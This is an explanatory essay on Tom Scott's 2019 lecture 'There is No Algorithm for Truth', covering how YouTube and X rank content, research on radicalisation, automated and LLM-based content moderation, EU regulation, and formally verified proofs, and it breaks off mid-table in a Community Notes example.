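# Tom Scott's 2019 Royal Institution lecture "There is No Algorithm for Truth"

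## What is the lecture, and what did Scott argue in it?

"There is No Algorithm for Truth" is a talk about science communication that Tom Scott, a British presenter and YouTuber, gave at the Royal Institution in London in 2019. It is about people who explain science on sites like YouTube, where software helps choose what each viewer sees and success is measured in views.

Scott, born in 1984 or 1985, studied linguistics at the University of York and is a former web developer. His YouTube channel became popular after 2014, when he began *Things You Might Not Know*, a series of factual videos, and he has since covered language, geography and computing. Thinking Digital's *Tom Scott*, a conference biography written when he had two million subscribers, describes him telling "stories of possible futures, alternate histories" on stage. By November 2026 the channel had 6.75 million subscribers.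 In the lecture, Scott was discussing a system that he used every day and had a stake in.

The Royal Institution, an independent charity on Albemarle Street, works to connect the public with science and has held a royal charter since 1800. It films many of its theatre talks for YouTube. TheTVDB's *The Royal Institution*, a catalogue of the channel's videos, lists the release date of Scott's talk as 24 October 2019. The event took place earlier, probably by some weeks, since the next talk in the catalogue, Roma Agrawal's on skyscrapers, was released on 30 October, six weeks after it was filmed.

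Strictly, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. In discussions of platforms, the word usually means the software that chooses what each user sees, more precisely called a recommendation system. It selects and orders items by predicting how each user will respond. Engineers build such systems by machine learning, which means they fit the software to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples here are records of what people clicked and how long they watched. Engineers also choose an objective, a measurable quantity for the system to increase, such as watch time. The fitting process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's predictions match the records well. The engineers know what objective they chose, but they cannot easily tell from those numbers why a particular video did well.

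The published descriptions of Scott's talk are only a few sentences long and leave out his examples and the order of his points. The video's own description opens with the question "How does science get communicated in an age of social media?" Class Central, a directory of online courses, describes a talk about being popular on the internet and about "the tension between view counts and truth". Promotional descriptions are weak evidence of what Scott argued, but the tension is real. A view count rises when somebody plays a video, whether the video is right or wrong. Spending another week checking a claim doesn't raise the count unless the checking also brings in viewers.

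### Three readings of the title

The lecture's title might mean that platforms do not rank by truth, that software cannot reliably police falsehood on the scale of a platform, or that no procedure could decide what is true. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

Descriptions of the talk support only the claim about ranking, which concerns what companies choose to measure. If the objective is watch time, a video's accuracy affects its position only by changing how long people watch. This could hurt accurate videos, or help them if viewers abandon channels that mislead them. People were already arguing about which was happening when Scott spoke. In a blog entry titled *20th March 2018*, Simon Willison (2018) passed on the charge that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalising instruments" of the century. The claim also depends on decisions that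 a company could reverse. YouTube could add a measure of reliability to its objective, though somebody would have to make the judgements behind it.

Policing falsehood is a different job, which belongs to content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users post. The Royal Institution itself removes comments that promote disinformation and reserves the right to withhold a filmed talk for scientific or factual inaccuracies. People can make those judgements one at a time for a channel that released some eighty videos in 2019, but a platform with a billion users needs classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "breaks the rules" and "does not". How well classifiers would have to work depends partly on what they are compared with. The narrator of an explainer about YouTube on VoiceTube, a site that hosts captioned videos, complains that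 the system cannot tell reliable information from conspiracy clickbait, then concedes that "neither can a lot of people". Scott's title suggests a claim of this kind, but the descriptions of his talk don't show him making it.

Read literally, the title is a true mathematical statement, though nothing in the descriptions suggests that Scott meant it that way. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians can translate "this program eventually stops" into a statement about whole numbers, so an algorithm that sorted every statement about whole numbers into true and false would do what Turing showed to be impossible. This has little bearing on YouTube, because it does not rule out an algorithm that is right about nearly all the claims people post. Judging those claims mostly depends on evidence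 about the world, which is a separate difficulty.

### Scott on automated systems, before and after

In a five-minute video of 15 May 2017, Scott had argued that YouTube's algorithm was a "black box". Tubefilter (2017), a news site about online video, reported that he started from a paper in which YouTube said it was applying Google's research on neural networks, machine-learning systems made of many simple connected units. He argued that YouTube can set which details such a system favours or suppresses, but cannot look inside and explain how the system combines them to promote one video over another. According to the video's description, reproduced in TheTVDB's *Why The YouTube Algorithm Will Always Be A Mystery* (2023), YouTube used to refuse to tell anyone how its algorithm worked and is now unable to.

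"Can't" is slightly too strong. Tubefilter objected that outsiders could still try to reverse engineer the system's behaviour, and YouTube itself knows what objective it set. It is still unclear why one video did well and another didn't. But finding out whether accuracy was part of the objective doesn't require understanding how the system works internally, so the claim that platforms do not rank by truth would hold even if engineers learned to explain every recommendation.

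After the lecture, Scott turned to what AI can produce. In a video covered in January 2021, he challenged another YouTuber, Jordan Harrod, to make a deepfake (an AI-generated likeness) of him for $100. Three years later he paused his channel after a decade of weekly uploads, saying he was exhausted. Soon afterwards he noted that other makers of longer videos were also cutting back as views and advertising revenue fell. He predicted "difficult years", partly because of the rise of "junk zero-effort generative AI channels".

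That worry is about supply, while the 2017 video was about explanation. A system that ranks by expected watch time will not rank the researched video above the generated one if viewers would watch both for equally long, and the generated one costs far less to make. Scott returned to weekly uploads in March 2026 with an unscripted series he filmed on a road trip around England's historic counties.

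## Do recommendation systems favour falsehood?

To test the claim that platforms favour falsehood, we need to know what engineers designed the system to increase and what people actually watched. YouTube's engineers described their objective three years before Scott's talk.

### How YouTube ranked videos

Paul Covington and colleagues at Google described YouTube's recommendation system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), probably the paper Scott started from in his 2017 video. According to a 2016 summary on The Morning Paper, a computer science research blog, the engineers fitted about a billion adjustable numbers to hundreds of billions of examples.

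One neural network cut the catalogue from millions of videos to a few hundred candidates. It represented each video and each viewer as a list of numbers. To compute a viewer's list, it averaged the lists for the videos that person had watched, did the same for their past searches, added facts such as location, and passed the result through several layers of calculation. It then picked the videos whose lists were closest to the viewer's.

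Another network then scored each candidate, using hundreds of further details about the video and how the viewer had responded to similar ones. The score estimated how long, on average, the viewer would watch the video each time it appeared on their screen. YouTube showed the viewer the candidates with the highest scores.

The engineers trained the ranking network on records of past impressions. An impression that the viewer ignored counted once, and a click counted in proportion to the minutes watched. The network therefore learned to estimate the total minutes watched divided by the number of ignored impressions. Since people ignore most of what YouTube shows them, that ratio is close to the average minutes watched per impression.

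The engineers preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks "often promotes deceptive videos" that people don't finish. Invented figures for three videos about a vitamin show how much ranking by watch time helps.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Average minutes per click | Minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational title with nothing behind it | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Accurate account of the medical trials | 60 | 4 | 0.24 |
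| False story about a suppressed cure | 50 | 7 | 0.35 |

The video with the sensational title ranks first by clicks but last by watch time, where the false story ranks first. Ranking by watch time penalises deception only if viewers notice it and leave. If people stopped watching the false story after four minutes, its score would fall to 0.20 and the accurate video would rank first.

### The radicalisation charge and YouTube's reply

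The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the remark about a "radicalising instrument" that Simon Willison passed on in 2018. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, also publicly argued that the pursuit of watch time promoted divisive and conspiratorial videos. Critics feared a feedback loop in which a person watches a mildly partisan video, the system offers a stronger one because similar people kept watching it, and the person's new history then leads to something stronger again. Some examples concerned plain falsehood. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) cites a report that recommendations could lead from factual videos about the flu vaccine to anti-vaccination conspiracy theories.

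YouTube promised on 25 January 2019 to recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, and less "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. The promise came a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on the problem, as Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next*, an article for *Fortune*. YouTube's examples were phoney miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. People could still find such videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers might still see them among their recommendations. Human evaluators helped to train the system by judging the quality of videos using public guidelines.

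YouTube had therefore begun to factor truth, or at least evaluators' views of it, into its ranking nine months before the Royal Institution released Scott's talk. YouTube expected the change to affect less than one per cent of its content.

YouTube also said that it had moved some years earlier from counting views to measuring satisfaction, using likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". Surveys can correct for videos that people watch and then regret, but they are less useful against persuasive falsehoods, because someone who believes in a phoney cure may be satisfied with the video about it.

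In June YouTube (2019) reported that views of borderline content from recommendations had dropped by more than 50% in the United States. By December, after more than 30 changes, it put the average drop at 70%. According to a later YouTube guide, the 70% refers to watch time from recommendations of channels to which the viewer did not subscribe. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* adds that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, less than meditation videos. YouTube itself defined "borderline" and measured the drop. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) noted that nobody had independently checked these figures against people's behaviour.

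### Looking for the rabbit hole, 2016 to 2022

Most researchers who tested the charge measured political extremity, since labelling a channel's politics is far easier than checking every claim in its videos. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They studied ordinary media channels and three other groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite" of right-wing activists who disown white supremacism, and the "Alt-right", who embrace it.

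Some commenters moved between these groups. Among people who had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, about 12% of those the researchers could still trace had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018. The figure was around 5% for people who had commented only on media channels.

It is harder to say whether YouTube's software moved them. The researchers simulated a viewer who follows recommendations at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five suggestions of related channels, the viewer met an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. When the viewer followed suggested videos instead, the rate was about one in 2,000. Even that figure is too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three-quarters of suggestions that led outside the collected channels. The researchers collected the recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube's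 announced change, and without any viewing history to personalise them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied viewers' behaviour, using desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. They found no trend towards more extreme videos as a session went on, which would be expected if recommendations drew people along step by step. Viewers of far-right videos also read a lot of far-right material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they were already interested in it when they came to YouTube. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time did rise, from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

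Browsing records, however, do not include the recommendations that people saw but did not follow, so Chen and colleagues used a browser extension that saved the recommendations next to each video. They followed 1,181 consenting Americans in the second half of 2020. They counted a person as entering a "rabbit hole" only if that person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching and subscribed to no channel of that type. This happened to 3.0% of participants, in 0.01% of all their video visits. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching extremist channels. About 41% of the recommendations beside an extremist channel's video led to another video from an extremist channel.

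*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimates what people would have watched without recommendations. The study used automated accounts built from the real histories of 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right material. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube's software had the same evidence about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top suggestion beside the video, one a random suggestion beside it, and one a random suggestion from the homepage.

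On average, accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by accounts that copied a person's viewing. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a related test, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 views but persisted on the homepage.

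### Why the answers differ

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the researchers compared different things. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether a route to extreme channels existed. The browsing records show how often people followed one, whatever their reason. The 2023 experiment with automated accounts separated the effect of recommendations from the viewer's own preferences, but only relative to what that viewer was already choosing, so a recommendation could be milder than a committed partisan's next choice and still be partisan.

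*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits using fresh accounts underestimate the problem, because the feared feedback loop can't start until an account has a history. It also argues that records of real people mix the system's influence with everything else that influences them. Accounts trained on partisan videos avoid both difficulties, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues objected that researchers had given some of them far more extreme viewing histories than any real person has. Such an audit measures what the system can do in extreme cases, which is useful, but it is a poor guide to what the system usually does.

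Averages can also hide a small but important group. The 2020 estimate was that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month, a tiny share of YouTube's audience. Chen and colleagues called their count of rabbit holes a lower bound and noted that the people most open to persuasion might have changed their views before 2019.

That last possibility is hard to exclude, since outsiders cannot run the 2018 system again. But YouTube's reforms cannot explain all the reassuring results, because three of the four years of browsing records predate the January 2019 change, and the researchers found no drift towards extremes within sessions in those years either. I think the strongest version of the radicalisation story, in which software routinely leads ordinary viewers to extreme videos, is probably wrong, but that the system did help a committed minority find more of what it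 wanted.

### Experiments on the feed itself

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. Giving people more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is evidence against rapid polarisation but provides little evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

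On X, formerly Twitter, longer exposure to the algorithmic feed did affect users' political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

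Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, mainly those of conservative activists, and that they kept following them afterwards. If so, past recommendations partly shaped people's present "demand". This makes it harder to interpret any study that treats existing tastes as independent of the system, including the comparison with automated accounts on YouTube.

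Gauthier and colleagues also compared the contents of the two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and posts from news organisations appeared there 58% less often. Activists' posts are not always less accurate than news reports, but a feed that replaces reporting with popular posts probably contains less information that has been checked.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. For a week, a browser extension re-ranked the feeds of those in the treatment groups, using a large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving those posts down the feed made people feel about 2.1 degrees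 warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people feel about 2.5 degrees colder.

Platforms would adopt such a change more readily if it didn't reduce user activity. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though the differences they measured were towards less activity. The Decoder, a news site about AI, however, reported that people with the cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

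### From extreme to false

Radicalisation and falsehood are separate questions, since a far-right video may contain no false statements and a video selling a phoney cure may have no political content. There is less evidence about falsehood than the volume of research on radicalisation suggests. Chen and colleagues summarise several audits from after 2019 in which watching misinformation still led to recommendations of similar videos on some topics, although such videos were rare among recommendations overall. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) describes a similar pattern for conspiracy videos and reports that watch history mattered more than a viewer's personal attributes.

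Reading misinformation on other websites may also affect what YouTube recommends. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tested this with 100 automated accounts. It compared the titles and transcripts of recommended videos with claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false. In a browser that allowed Google's tracking, similarity rose by 0.0134 on a scale whose maximum is 1. It did not rise in a browser that blocked tracking. The effect is small and the results are preliminary. The measure also may not distinguish videos that debunk a false claim from videos that promote it, because both use much the same words.

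A more direct test of ranking comes from X, which published much of its recommendation code in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the system and simulated the spread of posts, using data from the 2024 American election. They labelled posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to, so a true post from an unreliable site counts as low-credibility. X's software predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in each of several ways, then added the predictions up with fixed weights:

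score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1.0 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like + other terms

Suppose that a careful post has a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 4% chance of a like. Its score from these terms is 0.30. A sensational post with chances of 1.5%, 6% and 20% scores about 0.36 and ranks higher, because its extra reposts and likes outweigh its lower chance of a reply. In Li and Gao's data, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% of the engagement with high-credibility ones. Low-credibility posts gained their advantage from the way the score adds up different reactions, and did not necessarily attract more engagement overall.

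Changing the weights did little to reduce that advantage in the simulation, and sometimes increased it. A threshold worked better. The simulated system held each post back until it predicted that the post would get enough replies and quotations, which Li and Gao treat as signs of thought. This shifted exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing engagement. X has since changed its weights, cutting the one on replies to 5.0 in August 2026.

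No one would have to judge what is true to apply such a rule. But insults count as replies too, so people who wanted a larger audience would have a new reason to provoke them. The simulated gain might shrink once people adapted.

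## Can software moderate a platform's content on its own?

A platform can rank posts without deciding whether any are true, but before it can remove a post for being false, somebody has to decide what counts as false. On a large platform, software then has to apply that decision millions of times. Software is good at this when the evidence of a violation is in the post itself, as with nudity or a copy of a banned video. Misinformation is harder to detect because the evidence that a claim is false is usually outside the post.

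### How people build a moderation classifier

A platform's staff first write a policy, which can be very long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has 3,014 words and Meta's has 26,298. For misinformation, the staff have to decide which authorities to rely on, how much potential harm makes a false claim a violation, and whether to exempt satire or news reports that repeat the claim. A video arguing that a vaccine is riskier than officials admit might break one reasonable policy and comply with another.

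Reviewers then label examples according to the policy. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on labelling content with small language models, describes policies for front-line reviewers as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgement. This makes the labels more consistent, but the policy's writers have to anticipate difficult cases or tell reviewers when to pass them on. Reviewers' biases can still affect the labels. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites research in which classifiers for abusive language gave disproportionate scores to text in dialect and had difficulty with posts that argue against abuse.

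Next, engineers fit a model to the labelled examples to predict what a reviewer would decide, not whether a claim is true. If the reviewers share a mistaken belief, even a model that fits their labels perfectly will reproduce the error.

The classifier's judgments also depend on the policy used to label its training data. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta trained to spot unsafe chatbot prompts and answers, on 1,000 Bluesky posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. They judged none of the posts unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 15% of them using its own categories, and still flagged 4% when given Bluesky's policy.

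The finished classifier scores each new item, and people set the thresholds at which the platform acts, such as one score for automatic removal and a lower one for human review. YouTube normally has people check what its software flags, and every quarter they find that millions of flagged videos break no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* lists spam and re-uploads of banned videos among the content that software removes automatically.

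### Why most flagged videos can be innocent

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 videos break a misinformation rule, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 videos that break the rule, along with 49,500 false positives from the 990,000 that don't. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged videos break the rule. Acceptable videos outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than catching 95% of the rest.

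Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more violations through. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented figures for the same classifier at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Violations missed | Share of flagged videos that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 | 49,500 | 500 | 16% |
| Medium | 7,000 | 4,950 | 3,000 | 59% |
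| High | 4,000 | 495 | 6,000 | 89% |

A platform could automatically remove the 4,495 videos above the high threshold and have people check the other 54,505 above the low one. At five minutes a video, that would take about 4,500 hours. Checking only those above the medium threshold would take about 620 hours, but 3,000 violations would stay up. A better classifier would reduce both kinds of error, but with any classifier, somebody has to decide how many doctors' videos it is acceptable to remove to catch one more phoney cure.

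### YouTube without its reviewers

In 2020 YouTube had to make that decision quickly. On 16 March, as the pandemic emptied its offices, it announced that it would rely more on software and warned that the software might remove some acceptable videos. It chose to let the software remove more videos without human review. Limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

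YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, by its own account more than double the previous quarter's total. Its software first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reinstated about 41,000 of the appealed videos (a quarter) between January and March, and 161,000 (half) between April and June.

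Those 161,000 videos are only 1.4% of the removals, but uploaders appealed against fewer than 3%. If the remaining removals were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly took down about 5.7 million videos. The true number is probably much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But it is probably well above 161,000, because YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can cost someone their channel, for removals that no person had reviewed, so uploaders had less reason to appeal.

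YouTube changed the thresholds as well as the number of reviewers, so the episode is not a clean test of the software. It also reveals little about misinformation in particular, because YouTube included misinformation removals under spam and scams until the second quarter of 2022, when it began counting them separately, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

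By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that the software had failed to match their accuracy. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, defended the software's speed in a *Financial Times* interview summarised in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Of the videos YouTube removed that quarter, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Claire Wardle, a co-founder of First Draft, a non-profit that studied misinformation, told the newspaper that AI had become much better at detecting violence and pornography. She thought a rambling three-hour conspiracy video was harder to assess, since even people might struggle to judge it.

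### What people can't do at this scale

Moderation software is imperfect, but large platforms carry too much content for people to review all of it carefully. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to the EU over four months from September 2023. Most were automated. TikTok alone reported 235 million, and it had 5,827 moderators. If they had made all those decisions by hand, each would have made about 330 a day without a day off, not counting posts they reviewed and took no action on.

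People are also slower than software. When moderators in France found a TikTok video themselves rather than through software, the platform typically took more than 30 days to act. A correct decision about a false election rumour is of little use after a month.

Software moderates best when a person has already judged the content. In hash-matching, software computes a short code from a file and compares it with the codes of files that people have identified as, for example, terrorist propaganda. It can then block a copy before anyone watches it, so reviewers do not have to see the same killing again. YouTube also uses machine learning to find videos that resemble ones it has removed. Resemblance is weaker evidence than an exact match, because a video that debunks another can look similar to it.

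### Language models that read the policy

A platform can put its policy in a large language model's instructions, so it can change a rule without collecting thousands of new labels. In the main experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, models that read both text and images judged 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers had labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The table compares Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, with two of the models on 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

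| System | Share of violations found | Share of flagged posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's moderation service | 12% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |

Gemini found more than five times as many violations as Bluesky's service, but nearly half of its flags were wrong by the researchers' standard. Bluesky users published about 3.7 million posts a day during the study, so at the same rates Gemini would wrongly flag roughly 50,000 posts a day. These estimates are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules. Newer models may also do better. The models were far more precise on posts that Bluesky had already flagged. About 88% of Gemini's flags on those posts were correct, partly because 84% of the posts did break the rules.

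Giving the models specific rules and exceptions, as well as category names and definitions, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and made their decisions more accurate overall. Given the full policy, none of the leading models flagged any of the posts from verified organisations.

The models were also fairly consistent. Adding or removing parts of the policy left 95–96% of their decisions unchanged, and different models usually chose the same label. When their labels differed, they tended to cite different rules. Google's Gemma 4 would label a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 would label it safe and cite an exception. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of them. A platform could get consistent answers by using one model for every decision, but it would then impose one debatable reading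 of its policy on everyone.

A platform could instead let software decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people, as long as the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with Jev and Laya, two models that accept written rules but return a choice and a probability instead of free text. In several of their tests, Jev's confidence was useful for selecting cases for human review, while Laya's was less useful.

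Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, acknowledge that language models could save moderators time and protect their mental health, but argue that a written policy cannot fully control what a model does. They also report that cost, bias and weaker performance in languages other than English had kept platforms from widely using such models on their own.

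The Bluesky results are good evidence that a model can apply a complicated rulebook, but they do not test the harder part of policing falsehood. The main categories in Bluesky's service, such as pornography, threats and self-harm, do not include misinformation. The researchers gave the models no videos and no outside sources to check claims against.

### Who can overrule the software

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 2024, mainly regulates how platforms make these decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must tell the user what it did, which facts and law or rule it relied on, whether it used software, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms must also publish the error rates of their automated systems.

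These duties give outsiders only a limited ability to check platforms' decisions. The public database of decisions contains no links to the posts, so nobody can use it to tell whether a decision was right. The platforms also write the entries themselves. Papaevangelou and Votta found that X reported making every decision by hand, although it mentioned automated tools in its transparency reports.

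Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform about its moderation decisions, and software alone may not decide those complaints. The platform must decide them under "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). This rule does not cover the original decision. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 741,820 notices from the EU of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, more than half of them about copyright, and processed 221,631 with no human involvement.

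Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That 30% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, for the same reason that YouTube's reinstatements in 2020 were not.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Their rulings do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage in good faith. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, complained that it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible cases because YouTube had sent it none of the disputed content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

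In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain their objections or supply evidence. Meta denied breaking the law but later offered changes, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reported that users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

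### The retreat from misinformation rules

In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Most misinformation is legal, so a company can largely stop policing it by changing its terms or its thresholds for acting on posts.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme in favour of Community Notes, which users write. It also said that it would set a much higher confidence threshold for its software to remove a post. In the example of the million videos, this higher threshold corresponds to a lower row of the table, with fewer wrongful removals and more violations left up.

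In December 2024, YouTube told its reviewers to leave up videos they thought were in the public interest even if as much as half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, promised people a chance to rejoin the platform if YouTube had terminated their channels under COVID-19 and election rules that it no longer enforced.

Meta has moved more cautiously in Europe. In a report on its EU practices updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how the January 2025 changes should apply there. Elsewhere it has continued to loosen moderation. In November 2026 it restored Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group it had banned, to Facebook and Instagram while measles cases were rising in the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status*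 (2026).

YouTube still tells the EU that it removes misinformation that breaks its policies and promotes reliable sources. Its only rule on climate change is that videos contradicting the scientific consensus may not carry advertisements. Two fact-checking organisations tested whether YouTube enforces that rule for Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* (2026). An AI model picked out 894 French and Spanish videos that probably broke it. Fact-checkers reviewed the most-viewed ones, confirmed 82 violations and reported them, along with 81 more from known repeat offenders. YouTube answered none of the reports, and fewer than 5% of the videos showed signs of losing their advertisements within 72 hours. TikTok bans climate misinformation, but it restricted only a small minority of the videos the fact-checkers reported to it and rejected all 147 of their appeals.

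## Can an AI system judge what is true?

To settle whether a claim is true, people need a standard, such as a set of axioms or a trusted table of statistics, and a way to check the claim against it. Software can often do the checking, but choosing the standard is harder to automate, because the software would need another standard to choose well.

### Where software can check every step

Mathematicians have the clearest agreed standard. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, the author writes out every step, and a program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, yet Lean's users certified it as correct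 the next day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for the certification. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Finally, experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which software could not do alone because a checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

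People were also certain of the proof before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks and drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but the guide still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

This is consistent with Turing's result, because a checker needs a proof to check. A program that tries every possible proof in order will eventually find a proof of a statement if one exists. But some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, and for those the search never ends. No program can always tell in advance which searches will end.

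Most public claims have no such standard. Whether crime has risen in a city depends on which crimes and years people compare, and on whether they trust police records or surveys of victims. Once they agree on these choices, checking the claim is simple arithmetic. For breaking news, the evidence may not exist yet.

### Measuring agreement instead

Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections, avoids choosing a standard of evidence by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors attach short notes to posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then fits a model to all the ratings:

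predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The software is not given anyone's politics, so it infers each viewpoint number from who tends to agree with whom. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that negative numbers largely correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. The note term measures the approval that viewpoints cannot explain, and X displays a note only if this term is high enough.

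Suppose nine raters have a viewpoint of −1 and one has a viewpoint of +1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the overall average is 0.5, every rater term is zero, and a note needs a term of at least 0.4.

| Ratings from the nine on the left | Rating from the one on the right | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Displayed? |
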